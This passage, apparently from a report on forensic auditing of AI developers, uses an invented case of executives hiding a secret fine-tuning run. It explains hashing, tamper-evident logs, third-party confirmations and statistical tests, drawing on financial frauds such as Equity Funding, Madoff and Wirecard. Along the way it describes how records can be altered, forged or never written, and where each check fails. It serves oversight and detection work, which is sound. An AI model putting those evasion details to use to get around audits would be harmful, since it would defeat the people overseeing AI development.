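The inventory is practical because the machines that store the files can compute the hashes themselves. If the 500 petabytes sit on 1,000 storage servers and each reads a gigabyte a second, they can hash everything in about six days. At 200 bytes per entry, an inventory of a billion files takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The auditors then hash the inventory itself, and the company's lawyers, the auditors and a third party each keep a copy of the resulting 64-character hash.

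Here are three lines of such an inventory, with invented and shortened hashes, and the result of hashing the same files again two weeks later:

| File | Size in bytes | Hash on 10 November | Hash on 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| scheduler-jobs-april | 48,211,904 | 9c41e07a | 9c41e07a |
| storage-reads-april | 730,118,656 | 5be2d913 | e07f3a66 |
| routing-history | 2,406,112 | 71d8b05c | 71d8b05c |

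Someone has changed the second file, although its size is the same. Because the auditors also have a full copy, item E-07, they can compare the two versions line by line. On 10 November, the file listed "ml-shared" as the account that read the flagship checkpoint. It now lists "ml-backup", a name of the same length, which makes the read look like a routine backup. Without the full copy, the auditors would know that the file had changed but not how.

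Many files change for good reasons. A log still in use keeps growing, so the auditors should record its length and hash only that much of it. If they hash the same number of bytes from the start two weeks later, the result should be identical. For a busy database, they can use a snapshot, which many storage systems offer. It preserves the data as it stood at one moment while the live copy keeps changing.

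The auditors also need some assurance that the storage servers reported the correct hashes. They can choose files at random, read them on their own machine and hash them again. If 1% of the reported hashes were false, a random sample of 300 files would include at least one false hash about 95% of the time. A sample that size would almost certainly miss a single false hash among a billion, so the auditors should recompute the hash of every file that matters to the allegation.

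The selected records might come to 20 terabytes: the logs, the code histories, the files matching the April inventory, and the flagship checkpoint the job opened. Copying them over the same link would take less than half an hour. An inventory taken in November covers only the storage the company has disclosed. Auditors also need other tests to determine whether somebody altered a record in October.

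The weights are the hardest evidence to seal. One option is to encrypt a copy, leave the disk in a safe on the company's premises and give the key to an outside law firm. The company then can't read or usefully alter the copy, and no one can steal the weights from the law firm. The company could still destroy the disk, but the auditors would notice. A neutral third party with a secure enough vault could hold a second encrypted disk.

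When a developer rents machines from a cloud provider, the auditors may never see a physical disk. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Mapping the Forensic Standard ISO/IEC 27037 to Cloud Computing* (2013) covers this situation. The auditors would usually need the provider to take the snapshots and export its own logs. Records that come straight from the provider have the advantage that the developer never handled them.

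### Secure rooms, split teams and supervised devices

Some material is too sensitive for the auditors to copy and take away. They can leave their phones outside and examine it in a secure room, like the one at OpenAI's office in the copyright case that authors brought against the company. American patent lawyers have long inspected opposing parties' source code under similar rules, which often limit how many pages they can print.

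*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes controlling this sort of visit with environments from which users can't export data, logs of each session, security screening for staff, hardware keys for logging in, and credentials that expire automatically. The paper, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on discussions with 39 experts and had Google's support. It rates the ability to modify a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access overall. A forensic auditor doesn't need to modify anything, so read-only access to the files and logs should be enough.

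The paper deals with organisations that evaluate models, and excludes regulators and police. A forensic examination would need to change some of its terms:

- It makes the developer responsible for reviewing evaluators' patterns of queries. If the developer's executives are under suspicion, a third party should do this instead.
- It suggests contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. The auditors' sealed copies have to survive until any dispute is over, which could take years.
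- It has the developer set credentials to expire. That is sensible, but the expiry date should be in the contract, so that nobody can end the examination early by letting a password lapse.

A company can also ask to show its most sensitive information to only some of the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. In the invented case, two engineers might enter the room with written questions from their colleagues, such as whether the checkpoint on a particular server derives from the flagship. They would leave with an answer and the correlation value, but no weights. Their colleagues have to trust them, so each engineer should run the comparison separately before they discuss it.

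Supervising the auditors' devices raises a similar difficulty. A guard who cannot read a screen can still make sure that nobody photographs it. The company may inspect a laptop for copied weights when it leaves the building, but if the laptop also holds interview notes, a neutral examiner should inspect it instead. The auditors should store their own work on machines they control, given what happened to the newspapers' search results at OpenAI.

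### Recording the auditors' own searches

The auditors should record what they do as carefully as what they find. For each search, they should record the exact query, the hash of the file they searched, the version of the tool and the number of results, even if it is zero. An outside expert can then run the query again on the sealed copy and should get the same number. Readers can also use the record to spot gaps, such as a search for "m-417" but not "m417".

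Auditors also leave traces in the company's systems. If an auditor opens the checkpoint store from a borrowed account, somebody may later mistake the entry in the access log for a suspect's. Giving auditors their own accounts with obvious names, such as "audit-1", prevents this and lets the company show which actions were not its own.

Every factual statement in the final report should cite a numbered item of evidence and a recorded query. For instance, the statement that the April job opened all 61 files would cite item E-07 and the search that counted them. The report should also state where the sealed copies are, who can authorise access to them, and where the chain of custody has a gap. A record with a gap can still be useful, but readers should be able to decide how much the gap matters.

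### Electronic records in American courts

A party that offers a record in an American court has to show that it is authentic, meaning that it is what the party says it is. For computer records, this often used to require a witness, even when nobody seriously doubted the records. Since December 2017, two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a written certificate instead.

Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. A qualified person certifies that the system produces an accurate result and explains how. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. A qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification shows the copy to be genuine, usually by matching its hash to the original's. Under both rules, the party offering the record must give the other side written notice and a fair chance to inspect the record and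 the certificate.

For the storage log, an engineer who maintains the system could give the first certificate and the auditors' forensics examiner could give the second. The custody record can easily support the examiner's certificate, but the engineer's is harder to rely on because the engineer works for the accused company and would be vouching for a system that a colleague may have tampered with. If the machines are rented, someone at the cloud provider would be a better choice than the company's engineer.

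A certificate addresses only authenticity, so an accurate copy of a forged log would satisfy Rule 902(14). The other side can still dispute the record's authenticity, or argue that the record is irrelevant, is hearsay or contains false information.

### The Theranos database

A copy can also be authentic but useless. Theranos, a blood-testing company, kept its patients' results and quality-control data in a custom-built database called the Laboratory Information System. The SEC and the Justice Department began requesting information about the company's databases in autumn 2015, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of a later ruling. In June 2018, prosecutors demanded a copy of the Laboratory Information System and the software needed to search it.

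The next day, an outside lawyer for Theranos suggested in an email that "we should just give DOJ the database and let them figure it out", expecting that the government would not know what to do with it. Other internal emails showed that opening the copy required a private key as well as a password, according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion to Suppress Evidence Denied for Theranos Defendant* (2021).

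Theranos handed over the copy in August on an encrypted hard drive, without the key. Soon afterwards its staff and contractors dismantled the servers that held the original, and nobody could then open either version. Prosecutors dated the destruction to about 31 August (Dark Daily, 2021).

Lawyers for Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, argued that the government had never tried to take the original servers and had waited more than a year to hire an expert to open the drive, according to Fox Business' *A Theranos database is useless. What happened?* Prosecutors blamed the company's conduct. In August 2021 the judge denied Holmes's motion to suppress evidence over the loss of the database.

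Both criticisms seem partly fair. The email suggests that the company's lawyers were content for prosecutors to struggle, though it doesn't show that anyone planned to withhold the key. But an expert who tried the drive the day it arrived would have noticed the problem when the servers may still have existed.

A hash would not have helped, because the hash of an encrypted file matches whether or not anyone has the key. The auditors in the invented case should therefore test each important copy before they release the original. They could restore the scheduler database on a clean machine, count April's jobs in the original and the copy, and look up "eval-sweep-3". They also need the keys, the software and someone who can explain the column names.

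### Documents from the insider

The auditors should treat any documents the employee brings with the same care as the company's, because an employee can misread a file or forge one. The auditors ask how and when the employee obtained each document, hash it before anybody opens it, and look for the company's original.

Suppose the employee supplies a screenshot of the routing rule, an email and a data file.

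The screenshot is the weakest evidence because anyone can easily edit one. It is still useful as a lead, since the auditors can check it against the rule's history, including details a forger would be unlikely to guess, such as the rule's internal number.

An email usually carries a message number that should also appear in the mail server's log. Many mail systems also add a digital signature, which the auditors can check with the company's published key. If the signature is valid, the signed text is very probably what the company's server sent, even if somebody has since deleted the company's copy. Internal messages may lack a signature, and a valid signature doesn't show who typed the message.

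The data file is the most valuable. It contains 3,000 example questions about which members of staff might speak to journalists, each with a model answer. Its hash matches one of the two files in the April folder that the auditors had been unable to identify. The employee can't have invented it later, because nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. The employee could in theory have planted it before the inventory of 10 April, so the auditors check the folder's write permissions and find that the employee had none.

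The auditors should make this comparison on their own copy of the inventory. Asking the company whether it recognises the file might expose the employee, since a company can give each person a slightly different version of a document to trace leaks. The chain-of-custody record could also expose the employee, because it is supposed to state who supplied each item. The auditors can write "source 1" in the main record and leave the name in a sealed envelope with their lawyer.

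Sources risk losing their jobs. In October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and the company defended its decision by citing a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

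These accounts are compatible, since people can break a confidentiality rule for what they believe are safety reasons. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) sees the dismissals as a sign that the public still hears about an AI developer's safety incidents only if the developer chooses to disclose them. Other employees may well conclude that they could lose their jobs for giving documents to outsiders.

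Under a 2016 US statute, a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under trade-secret law. This immunity does not cover disclosure to an engineer on an audit team, who is neither an official nor a lawyer. An employee should therefore get independent legal advice before giving the auditors anything, and the auditors' contract should state that staff may give them confidential documents without punishment.

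## How have auditors caught, and missed, forged financial records?

In the Equity Funding, Madoff and Wirecard frauds, which official inquiries have documented in detail, the people checking the records relied for years on documents from the company or its associates. They would probably have exposed each fraud sooner if they had asked a bank or a clearing house directly.

### Equity Funding

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold packages of mutual-fund shares and life insurance. Customers bought the shares, borrowed against them, and used the loans to pay for the insurance. Managers began inventing such loans as early as 1964, and from about 1969 they also invented insurance policies. They sold the invented policies to other insurers, which paid cash up front for the right to future premiums.

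By the end of 1972, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on Equity Funding's books was fictitious, according to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975). When the company went bankrupt in April 1973, its false or inflated assets came to $143.4 million.

Equity Funding's managers apparently forged most of the supporting documents only when an auditor asked for them. For the 1972 audit, staff had to produce a list of all the loans. They printed the genuine ones repeatedly, leaving out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each loan number so that the repeats would not stand out. Robertson (1973), in *Those daring young con men of equity funding*, reports that this made about 20,000 customers' programmes look like 50,000. The auditors chose 2,000 to check with the customers directly. Someone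 involved in the fraud obtained the sample, picked out the duplicates and gave the auditors substitute names and addresses, some of them belonging to friends who would confirm the loans.

The company also claimed to have $24 million of bonds in safekeeping at the American National Bank and Trust Company in Chicago. The conspirators rented an office there under the name "American National Trust" and sent letters to it until postal workers were used to delivering them. They addressed the auditors' confirmation request to this office and gave it to the auditors to post. An officer of the company went to Chicago to receive it and waited several days because the auditors had forgotten to post it. He apparently signed the form himself and sent it back.

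Another accounting firm, Peat Marwick, examined some policies for an insurer that had bought them. Fred Levin, Equity Funding's second-in-command, had always forbidden auditors to write to policyholders, saying it would "upset the salesmen". Peat Marwick therefore sent 66 letters to the salesmen, and 49 came back with confirmations. One participant in the fraud had the impression that the branches had been told to treat the letters as a mistake and simply confirm them.

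The fraud was exposed after the company fired an executive named Ronald Secrist. On 7 March 1973 he told the New York insurance regulator and a stock analyst what he knew. Illinois examiners arrived unannounced on 12 March, pretending to be on a routine visit. According to the *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr* (1973), state examiners working at the company's offices had still found no false policies or records by 30 March. That same day, Illinois examiners visited the real bank and learned that the bonds had never been there. The company's auditors, acting on tips from other employees, then telephoned people listed as policyholders. Six of the 35 they reached confirmed their policies.

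More than two weeks with the company's own files had therefore turned up less evidence than one visit to a bank and a few dozen telephone calls did. Insiders are not always so helpful. Garrett, who chaired the SEC, also told senators that in 1971 his staff had asked three former employees about suggestions that the company overstated its assets, and all three had said nothing was wrong.

The AICPA committee concluded that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given a reasonable chance of finding the fraud. The committee was judging its own profession's standards, but a jury also blamed individuals, and in May 1975 it convicted three of the accountants involved.

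### Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money while telling clients that he was trading shares and options for them. His staff used historical prices to invent trades after the fact, and computer programs to produce account statements listing them. They also forged reports from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the clearing organisation that keeps central records of who holds most American shares. The statements matched the reports because the same people had made both.

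Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, describes how the SEC missed this. Kotz, the agency's inspector general, found that it had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and carried out three examinations and two investigations. At no point did it verify Madoff's trading through an independent third party, though its staff came close several times:

| Inquiry | What SEC staff did | What they failed to do |
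|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Obtained DTC records from Madoff | Ask DTC for them |
| One of two examinations in 2004–05 | Drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulator, NASD, for trading data | Send it, because reviewing the data would take too long |
| The other examination in 2004–05 | Asked a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades, and heard that his account showed no activity | Follow up the answer |
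| Investigation begun in 2006 | Learned from NASD that Madoff had no options positions on a particular date | Take any further step |
| The same investigation | Drafted a letter to the European firms supposedly on the other side of his trades | Send it |

In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his Depository Trust Company account number and assumed they would call on Monday morning. "I thought it was the end, game over," he said later, according to the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*, but nobody checked his trading. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when clients asked for more money than he had and he confessed to his sons. By then the false account statements showed about $65 billion.

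Some outsiders found reason to doubt Madoff's claims without access to his records. In emails that the SEC found in 2004, some of them explained that the options exchange did not handle enough trades for those claims to be true. The SEC's examinations even helped Madoff, because he cited them to reassure hesitant investors.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, said that partner firms processed card payments for it in countries where it had no licence, and that much of the resulting money sat in trust accounts. The Financial Times published internal documents suggesting that three such partners accounted for half of Wirecard's revenue and almost all its profit. In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. The company's regular auditor was EY.

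KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes the obstacles KPMG faced in examining Wirecard's records. Wirecard supplied some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews. Almost all the documents were electronic copies whose authenticity KPMG could not verify. The management board said it kept no minutes of its meetings. A trustee had confirmed the balances in the trust accounts, but KPMG received no bank statements for about €1 billion of payments into them. The trustee had since ended the relationship and no longer answered Wirecard's enquiries.

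KPMG could not determine whether the partners' revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. It also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 and, with its analysis still unfinished, had no significant doubts about their authenticity. The partner business later turned out to be a sham, PYMNTS reports. A large volume of detailed, consistent data therefore offers little reassurance if all of it comes from the company or its partners, and the same applies to an AI developer's logs.

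Wirecard presented KPMG's cautious findings in its own favor. Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) said that no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery had emerged. Days later, its *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) argued that the partner revenues had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. KPMG had seen some of the evidence behind that verification, including balance confirmations from the partners, and considered it insufficient for a forensic investigation.

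KPMG had wanted confirmations directly from neutral offices of the banks, but the pandemic delayed them. In June 2020 two banks in the Philippines said that documents supposedly showing that they held Wirecard's money were forged and that Wirecard was not their client. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Four days later it said the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. The Financial Times later reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there, relying instead on documents from the trustee and Wirecard.

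### Tips and audits

Secrist's part in the Equity Funding case was fairly typical. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a global study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), tips first exposed 43% of frauds, and employees supplied 55% of those tips. Internal audits first exposed 15% and external audits only 2%, although 83% of the victims had their financial statements audited by an outside firm. Frauds caught by external audits had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 12 for those exposed by tips.

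The sample has several limits:

- Only certified fraud examiners took part, and each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Companies may be more likely to call in an examiner after a tip.
- Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable.
- The investigation had to be complete and the examiner reasonably sure who was responsible, so the study contains no undetected frauds and few unsolved ones.
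- All the cases involved people defrauding their own employer. Only 6% included false financial statements, the kind of fraud that an annual audit is best placed to find.

The median loss was $104,000, an amount the auditor of a large company might reasonably not look for. The 2% also counts only the cases that an external audit was the first to notice. A forensic examination usually begins after somebody has complained, so how well auditors can test a complaint is more relevant. In the Equity Funding case, auditors tested the complaint quickly once they spoke to outsiders.

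### What auditing standards now require

ISA 505, the international standard on external confirmations, deals with several of the tricks that worked on Equity Funding's auditors. A confirmation is a direct response from a third party to the auditor. The auditor must decide what to ask and whom to ask, check that requests are properly addressed, send them, and have the replies sent directly back to the auditor. If managers refuse to let the auditor contact someone, as Levin did, the auditor must ask why, look for other evidence, and consider whether the refusal suggests fraud. If the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor must report it to the board.

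A revised version of ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, will apply to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to investigate further if they have reason to think a document may not be authentic, and to find out about any whistleblowing programme at the company. The American equivalent, AS 2401, requires auditors to test accounting entries even where the controls look sound, because executives can override controls that bind everyone else. It also suggests visiting sites without notice and telephoning major customers and suppliers as well as writing to them.

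A surprise visit helps little if the auditors then work slowly. Levin had once worked for the Illinois insurance regulator and knew that examiners normally give notice, so he soon stopped believing the examiners' cover story. Over the weekend of 24 March, employees mixed false policies in with real ones to make them harder to count. An AI developer's staff could do something similar with job names if the auditors did not copy the scheduler's records on the first day.

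Interviewing people separately is more an investigator's habit than a rule in these standards. If two people describe the same meeting without hearing each other, the auditor can compare their accounts. Auditors investigating executives should probably also hold interviews away from the company's premises. Equity Funding's directors moved their last meeting to another floor after a cleaner found a tape recorder in the bathroom next to the chairman's office, with a cord running into the ceiling.

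### Asking outsiders about an AI developer

Several of a developer's suppliers could play the part that the bank played in these cases.

| Supplier | What the auditors would request | What the answer would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Every account linked to the company, its affiliates or its payment cards, with the machines and hours billed | What the rented machines computed, unless the provider kept suitable logs |
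| Chip or server seller | Serial numbers and delivery dates for everything sold to the company | Second-hand machines, or purchases through another firm |
| Data supplier | Each dataset delivered, with its date and recipient | Data the company collected or generated itself |
| Power company | Electricity delivered to each building, at the shortest interval on record | Which job used it, or whether a small job ran at all |

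If the auditors ask a cloud provider to confirm that the company rented 2,000 chips, the provider may truthfully say yes even if the company rents another 500 through a different account. Asking for a list of all the company's accounts gives the provider a chance to disclose the other 500. The auditors should also find the provider's contact details themselves, because an introduction from a company employee could lead them to a fake contact like the Chicago office.

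Auditors also need to know who owns the supplier. Equity Funding claimed to be owed $12.7 million by a Panamanian company and $9.1 million by one in Liechtenstein, and secretly controlled both. The AICPA committee thought that customary procedures might not have exposed these debts, because the debtors could have confirmed whatever the managers wanted. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell computing to AI developers they have invested in. That doesn't make their billing records false, but auditors would want to get the records from an employee of the provider who had no role in the investment.

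Cloud providers normally owe their customers confidentiality, so the developer would have to authorise the request. A developer could object that asking would disclose its plans or damage a commercial relationship. Some of these concerns will be genuine, and the auditors can often address them by asking for routine billing information without mentioning the allegation. If the developer still refuses, the auditors should tell the board and disclose the refusal in their report.

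Confirmations can make an empty search much more informative. In the earlier example, searching only the known machines gave a 0.72 chance of finding the secret run, so an empty search lowered its probability from 0.3 to about 0.11. Suppose that the run had a 20% chance of being on undisclosed rented machines, and that replies from cloud providers would reveal three-quarters of such runs. The overall chance of finding the run rises to

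0.72 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.87,

and an empty search now lowers the probability to about 0.05. The gain depends on asking the right providers, and a developer could have rented from a small one that the auditors have never heard of.

Stock counts also apply well to AI audits. An auditor can pick a machine from the company's list and look for it in the building to check that it exists, or pick a machine in the building and look for it on the list to check that the list is complete. The second count is more useful for finding hidden machines, but it covers only the rooms the auditor can enter.

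### Testing the storeroom machine and the engineer's story

In the invented case, the auditors want to check whether the company really scrapped the storeroom machine in August. They write to the manufacturer, which sends the serial number of every server it sold the company. All but one are in the asset register, and the missing one presumably belongs to the storeroom machine. They then write to the recycling firm that collects the company's old equipment. Its August records do not contain the missing serial number.

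The recycler may have made a mistake, or the company may have used another firm. But the machine could also still exist, with the model on it, and the auditors would not have learned this from the company's own register.

The auditors interview the data engineer and the executives' chief of staff at the same time, in separate rooms at a law firm. The engineer says the chief of staff asked for the training run in person, but the chief of staff says the engineer suggested it. The auditors can't tell who is right, but both interviewees accept that the run took place, which the company has denied.

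### Where the comparison with accounting fails

No supplier can confirm the April job itself, because it ran on the company's own chips and the company didn't buy the employees' messages in the job's data from anyone. A training run on a company's own machines may involve no outsider, whereas a bond purchase involves a seller and usually a bank.

The three financial frauds also mainly involved things that did not exist, such as bonds, trades and cash. An auditor could pick an item from the company's list and ask a third party about it. The executives' training run did exist, but the company left it off the list. Accountants have long known that omissions are harder to detect. The AICPA committee wrote that auditors cannot rule out unrecorded transactions. To find a concealed debt, for example, they might have to write to every possible creditor.

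Another advantage of accounting is double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in at least two accounts. If a company buys $1 million of bonds, its bonds go up by $1 million and its cash goes down by the same amount. At Equity Funding, the parent company's accounts did not match its insurance subsidiary's, so managers invented bonds to close the gap. The bonds were supposed to be in a bank, and examiners exposed the lie when they visited it. An AI developer has no general duty to record a training run in two places. Compute accounting would provide a similar check, but only if the company kept good enough records of its machines.

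AI also has no settled rules about which records a company must keep. Accountants broadly agree on what a sale is and when to record it, but two honest developers might disagree about whether restarting a crashed job creates a new training run, or whether a small adapter counts as a new model. If an auditor finds no record of who approved a run, someone may have deleted it, or the company may never have asked for approvals.

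Financial auditors also deliberately ignore errors below a threshold, called materiality, because such errors are unlikely to affect a reader's decisions. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, so a company that makes $1 billion might have a threshold of $50 million. The executives' job cost about $140,000, or about 0.3% of that threshold. A forensic auditor would have to judge importance by what the model could do and who controlled it, and there is no comparable rule of thumb for doing so.

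Finally, many financial frauds need ever more money. Equity Funding had to pay other insurers the renewal premiums on policyholders who did not exist, and it raised the cash by inventing more of them. An accountant calculated for Robertson that false policies with $1 million of premiums in the first year would require $250 million of new false insurance by the fifth year, and $3.7 billion in the tenth year alone. Madoff's scheme collapsed when he ran out of cash. But five executives could keep using a private model on a single server for years without training another one, so auditors can't count on this kind of secret coming out on its own.

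## Can fabricated or altered AI records be detected?

Auditors can catch some false records quite easily and others hardly at all. Someone who wants to hide the April job could alter, invent or delete a record, or prevent any system from recording the event.

| Problem | Example from the invented case | Tests that can reach it | When they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered record | "ml-shared" becomes "ml-backup" in the storage log | Comparison with an earlier hash or copy | No hash or copy survives from before the change |
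| Invented record | An approval form dated April that somebody wrote in November | Comparison with other systems; re-running part of the training | The same people control all the systems |
| Deleted record | The code branch that disappeared in October | Gaps in numbering; other logs that mention the missing record | Nothing else refers to it |
| Event never recorded | Requests that went straight to the model server | Physical measurements; totals; suppliers; people who were there | The event is too small to affect a total, and nobody talks |

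A test that detects one kind of falsification may be useless for detecting another. For example, comparing a file with a previously recorded hash can reveal that the file was altered later, but not that its contents were fabricated before the hash was recorded.

### Tamper-evident logs

A hash can reveal a change only if someone recorded the hash beforehand. The auditors in the invented case started hashing on 10 November, seven months after the job, so their hashes can't reveal changes made in October. A tamper-evident log avoids this problem by hashing entries as they arrive.

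The simplest design is a hash chain like Git's, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. A Merkle tree is faster to check. It combines hashes in pairs, like the bracket of a knockout tournament, until only one is left. Suppose a log has four entries from April:

- A: account "ml-shared" submits the job "eval-sweep-3"
- B: the job opens a flagship checkpoint
- C: the job opens 61 data files
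- D: the job saves a new checkpoint

If *H* is the hash function, the final hash, or root, is

root = *H*( *H*( *H*(A), *H*(B) ), *H*( *H*(C), *H*(D) ) ).

Changing, adding or deleting an entry changes the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. Suppose the company's software sent the root to an outside law firm that evening. If someone replaces "ml-shared" in November, *H*(A) changes, which changes the hash above it and then the root, so the root no longer matches the law firm's copy.

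To show an auditor that entry A is in the log, the company supplies A, *H*(B) and the combined hash of C and D. The auditor recomputes the root from these. Two hashes are enough for a log of four entries, and 30 are enough for a billion. The company doesn't have to reveal the other entries, which may contain trade secrets. If the log grows to eight entries, the new root is the hash of the old root and the root of the four new entries, so the auditor needs only one extra hash to check that the first four haven't changed.

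In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach designed a tamper-evident log for use with an untrusted logger. Auditors repeatedly require the logger to prove that particular entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw earlier. The design should be fast enough, since the 2009 version could add more than 1,750 entries a second. But it protects only entries made before the logger became dishonest, and Crosby and Wallach note that nobody knows when that happens.

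The log can therefore show that a record hasn't changed since the Merkle root left the company, but not that the record was true to begin with. For example, a Merkle tree would have preserved the misleading name "eval-sweep-3" that the data engineer gave a fine-tuning job.

If the company sends out the log's root hash every hour, anyone who wants to change an entry unnoticed has less than an hour to do it. The root hash should go to a timestamping service or to several outsiders, because a company that keeps the only copy can rebuild the whole tree. The company could also show one log to its board and another to its auditors, unless they compare root hashes. Browser makers faced a similar problem with the certificates that identify websites, which led to public "transparency logs". According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, people now use such logs for software and AI models as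 well. A public log of released models would not include private ones.

### What became of DeepMind's data audit

In March 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind, which was processing patients' records for British hospitals, announced a tamper-evident log for medical data. Suleyman and Laurie (2017), in *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit*, said that DeepMind's systems would record each use of a piece of data in a Merkle tree, along with the reason, such as checking a blood test for signs of acute kidney injury. Hospitals could search the log in real time and set alarms for unusual uses.

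The first technical challenge they listed was "no blind spots". The log would be of little use if software could read a patient's record without creating an entry. They planned to check for this with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a program can do, and with expert audits of the code and the data centre. Even with the proofs, the system would have needed auditors on site. DeepMind's own software would also have supplied the reason recorded in each entry, and the tree could not have shown whether it was the real reason.

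Later in 2017, DeepMind Health (2017) promised to launch the "first steps" by the end of the year, including a log of every access to patient data by people or machines. In June 2018, King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, wrote that the company was "continuing to build" the audit. According to Royal Free London, a hospital trust that used DeepMind's app Streams, it was announced that November that the app and its team would move to Google Health UK. In 2021, Google decided to shut Streams down. Olsen, in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*, relays a report that nearly all the trusts had already stopped using it. DeepMind does not appear to have announced a finished version of the audit.

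The reorganisation may have ended the project, so this doesn't show that the idea was unworkable. Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the auditability of access to data requests*, built a comparable system, VAMS, which lets people check who has accessed their personal data and lets auditors look for violations. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose for language models is also tamper-evident, but it has the same weakness, since an engineer can leave the logging off.

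### Comparing records from separate systems

In the invented case, the engineer and the chief of staff have both accepted that the April run took place, so the company can no longer deny it. On 26 November it says instead that "eval-sweep-3" was an authorised safety experiment that used only declared customer-service data. It supplies an approval form dated 8 April and a training log.

Hashing these files would protect them only from 26 November onwards. The auditors instead compare them with records from systems that other people run:

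- **Review system.** The form's number falls between the numbers of two forms that other teams filed on 25 November.
- **Payroll.** The manager who supposedly signed the form joined the company on 22 April.
- **Scheduler.** The training log gives the right machines and the right hours.
- **Storage.** The log's times for saving the six checkpoints match the times when the storage system recorded large files arriving.
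- **Network.** The log says the job crashed on the night of 13 April and was down for four hours. The network switches recorded steady traffic between its machines all night.

The first two comparisons are strong evidence that somebody wrote the form in November. The document system shows that it was uploaded from the chief of staff's account, though someone else may have written it. The training log is harder to judge. It agrees with the scheduler and storage records, but a forger who had those records open while writing it could have made it match. The crash it records is suspicious because a forger who knows that real runs crash might add one for realism, but it could also be a mistake in a genuine log.

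Records from six systems can be compared in fifteen pairs, and a contradiction in any pair is enough to expose a forged run if it has no innocent explanation. Honest records also contradict each other, because clocks drift and people rename things, so the auditors should run the same comparisons on a few hundred undisputed jobs to learn how often this happens. Suppose 4% of ordinary jobs have a mismatch like the one in the network records, and the auditors guess that half of forged jobs would. Finding that mismatch then multiplies the odds of forgery by 0.5 ÷ 0.04, or 12.5. If 40% of ordinary jobs have it, finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

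Agreement between two systems is also weak evidence if the same people can write to both, as with Madoff's account statements and clearing reports. Before comparing records, the auditors should list who could write to each system last April or at any time since. Payroll records are useful because the people who run payroll usually have no access to the training cluster, and an outside payroll firm may hold its own copy.

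Auditors can also check records against people's memories, which are a separate source of evidence. Baker and colleagues list interviews among six largely independent ways to verify what a country does with its AI chips, because inconsistent answers may reveal a violation. They consider interviews ready to use but are unsure how effective they would be, since that depends on how well accomplices lie.

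### Benford's law and other statistical tests

Forensic accountants sometimes look for invented figures with Benford's law. In many sets of numbers, the share that begin with the digit *d* is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

About 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who make up invoices often spread the first digits too evenly.

Benford's law works best on large sets of numbers that range from very small to very large with no fixed limits. Many AI records are not like that, so an honest company could fail the test. The loss in a fine-tuning run might stay between 1.6 and 2.4, so every value begins with 1 or 2. Engineers often request chips in whole servers of eight, so 8 would be far too common as a first digit. Job lengths cluster just below whatever time limit the scheduler imposes.

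The accelerator-hours charged to each job might fit Benford's law better, since they range from less than one to millions. If somebody invented thousands of jobs to account for unexplained hours, a test of first digits could reveal it. The company's undisputed jobs from another quarter would probably be a better baseline than Benford's law, but neither comparison would find one false job among 600,000.

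Other statistical tests look at the training itself. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, trained three kinds of small neural network, with at most about 500,000 weights, and tampered with some of the runs. In one form of tampering, they reversed the direction of some of the adjustments that training makes to the weights. They measured what they call the effective signal,

(mean adjustment)² ÷ (mean of the squared adjustments).

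Reversing the sign of an adjustment leaves its square unchanged. But reversing a share *s* of the adjustments multiplies their mean by (1 − 2*s*), so the effective signal falls to (1 − 2*s*)² of its normal level. Reversing 30% cuts the signal to 16% of normal, and the check detected every run with that much tampering.

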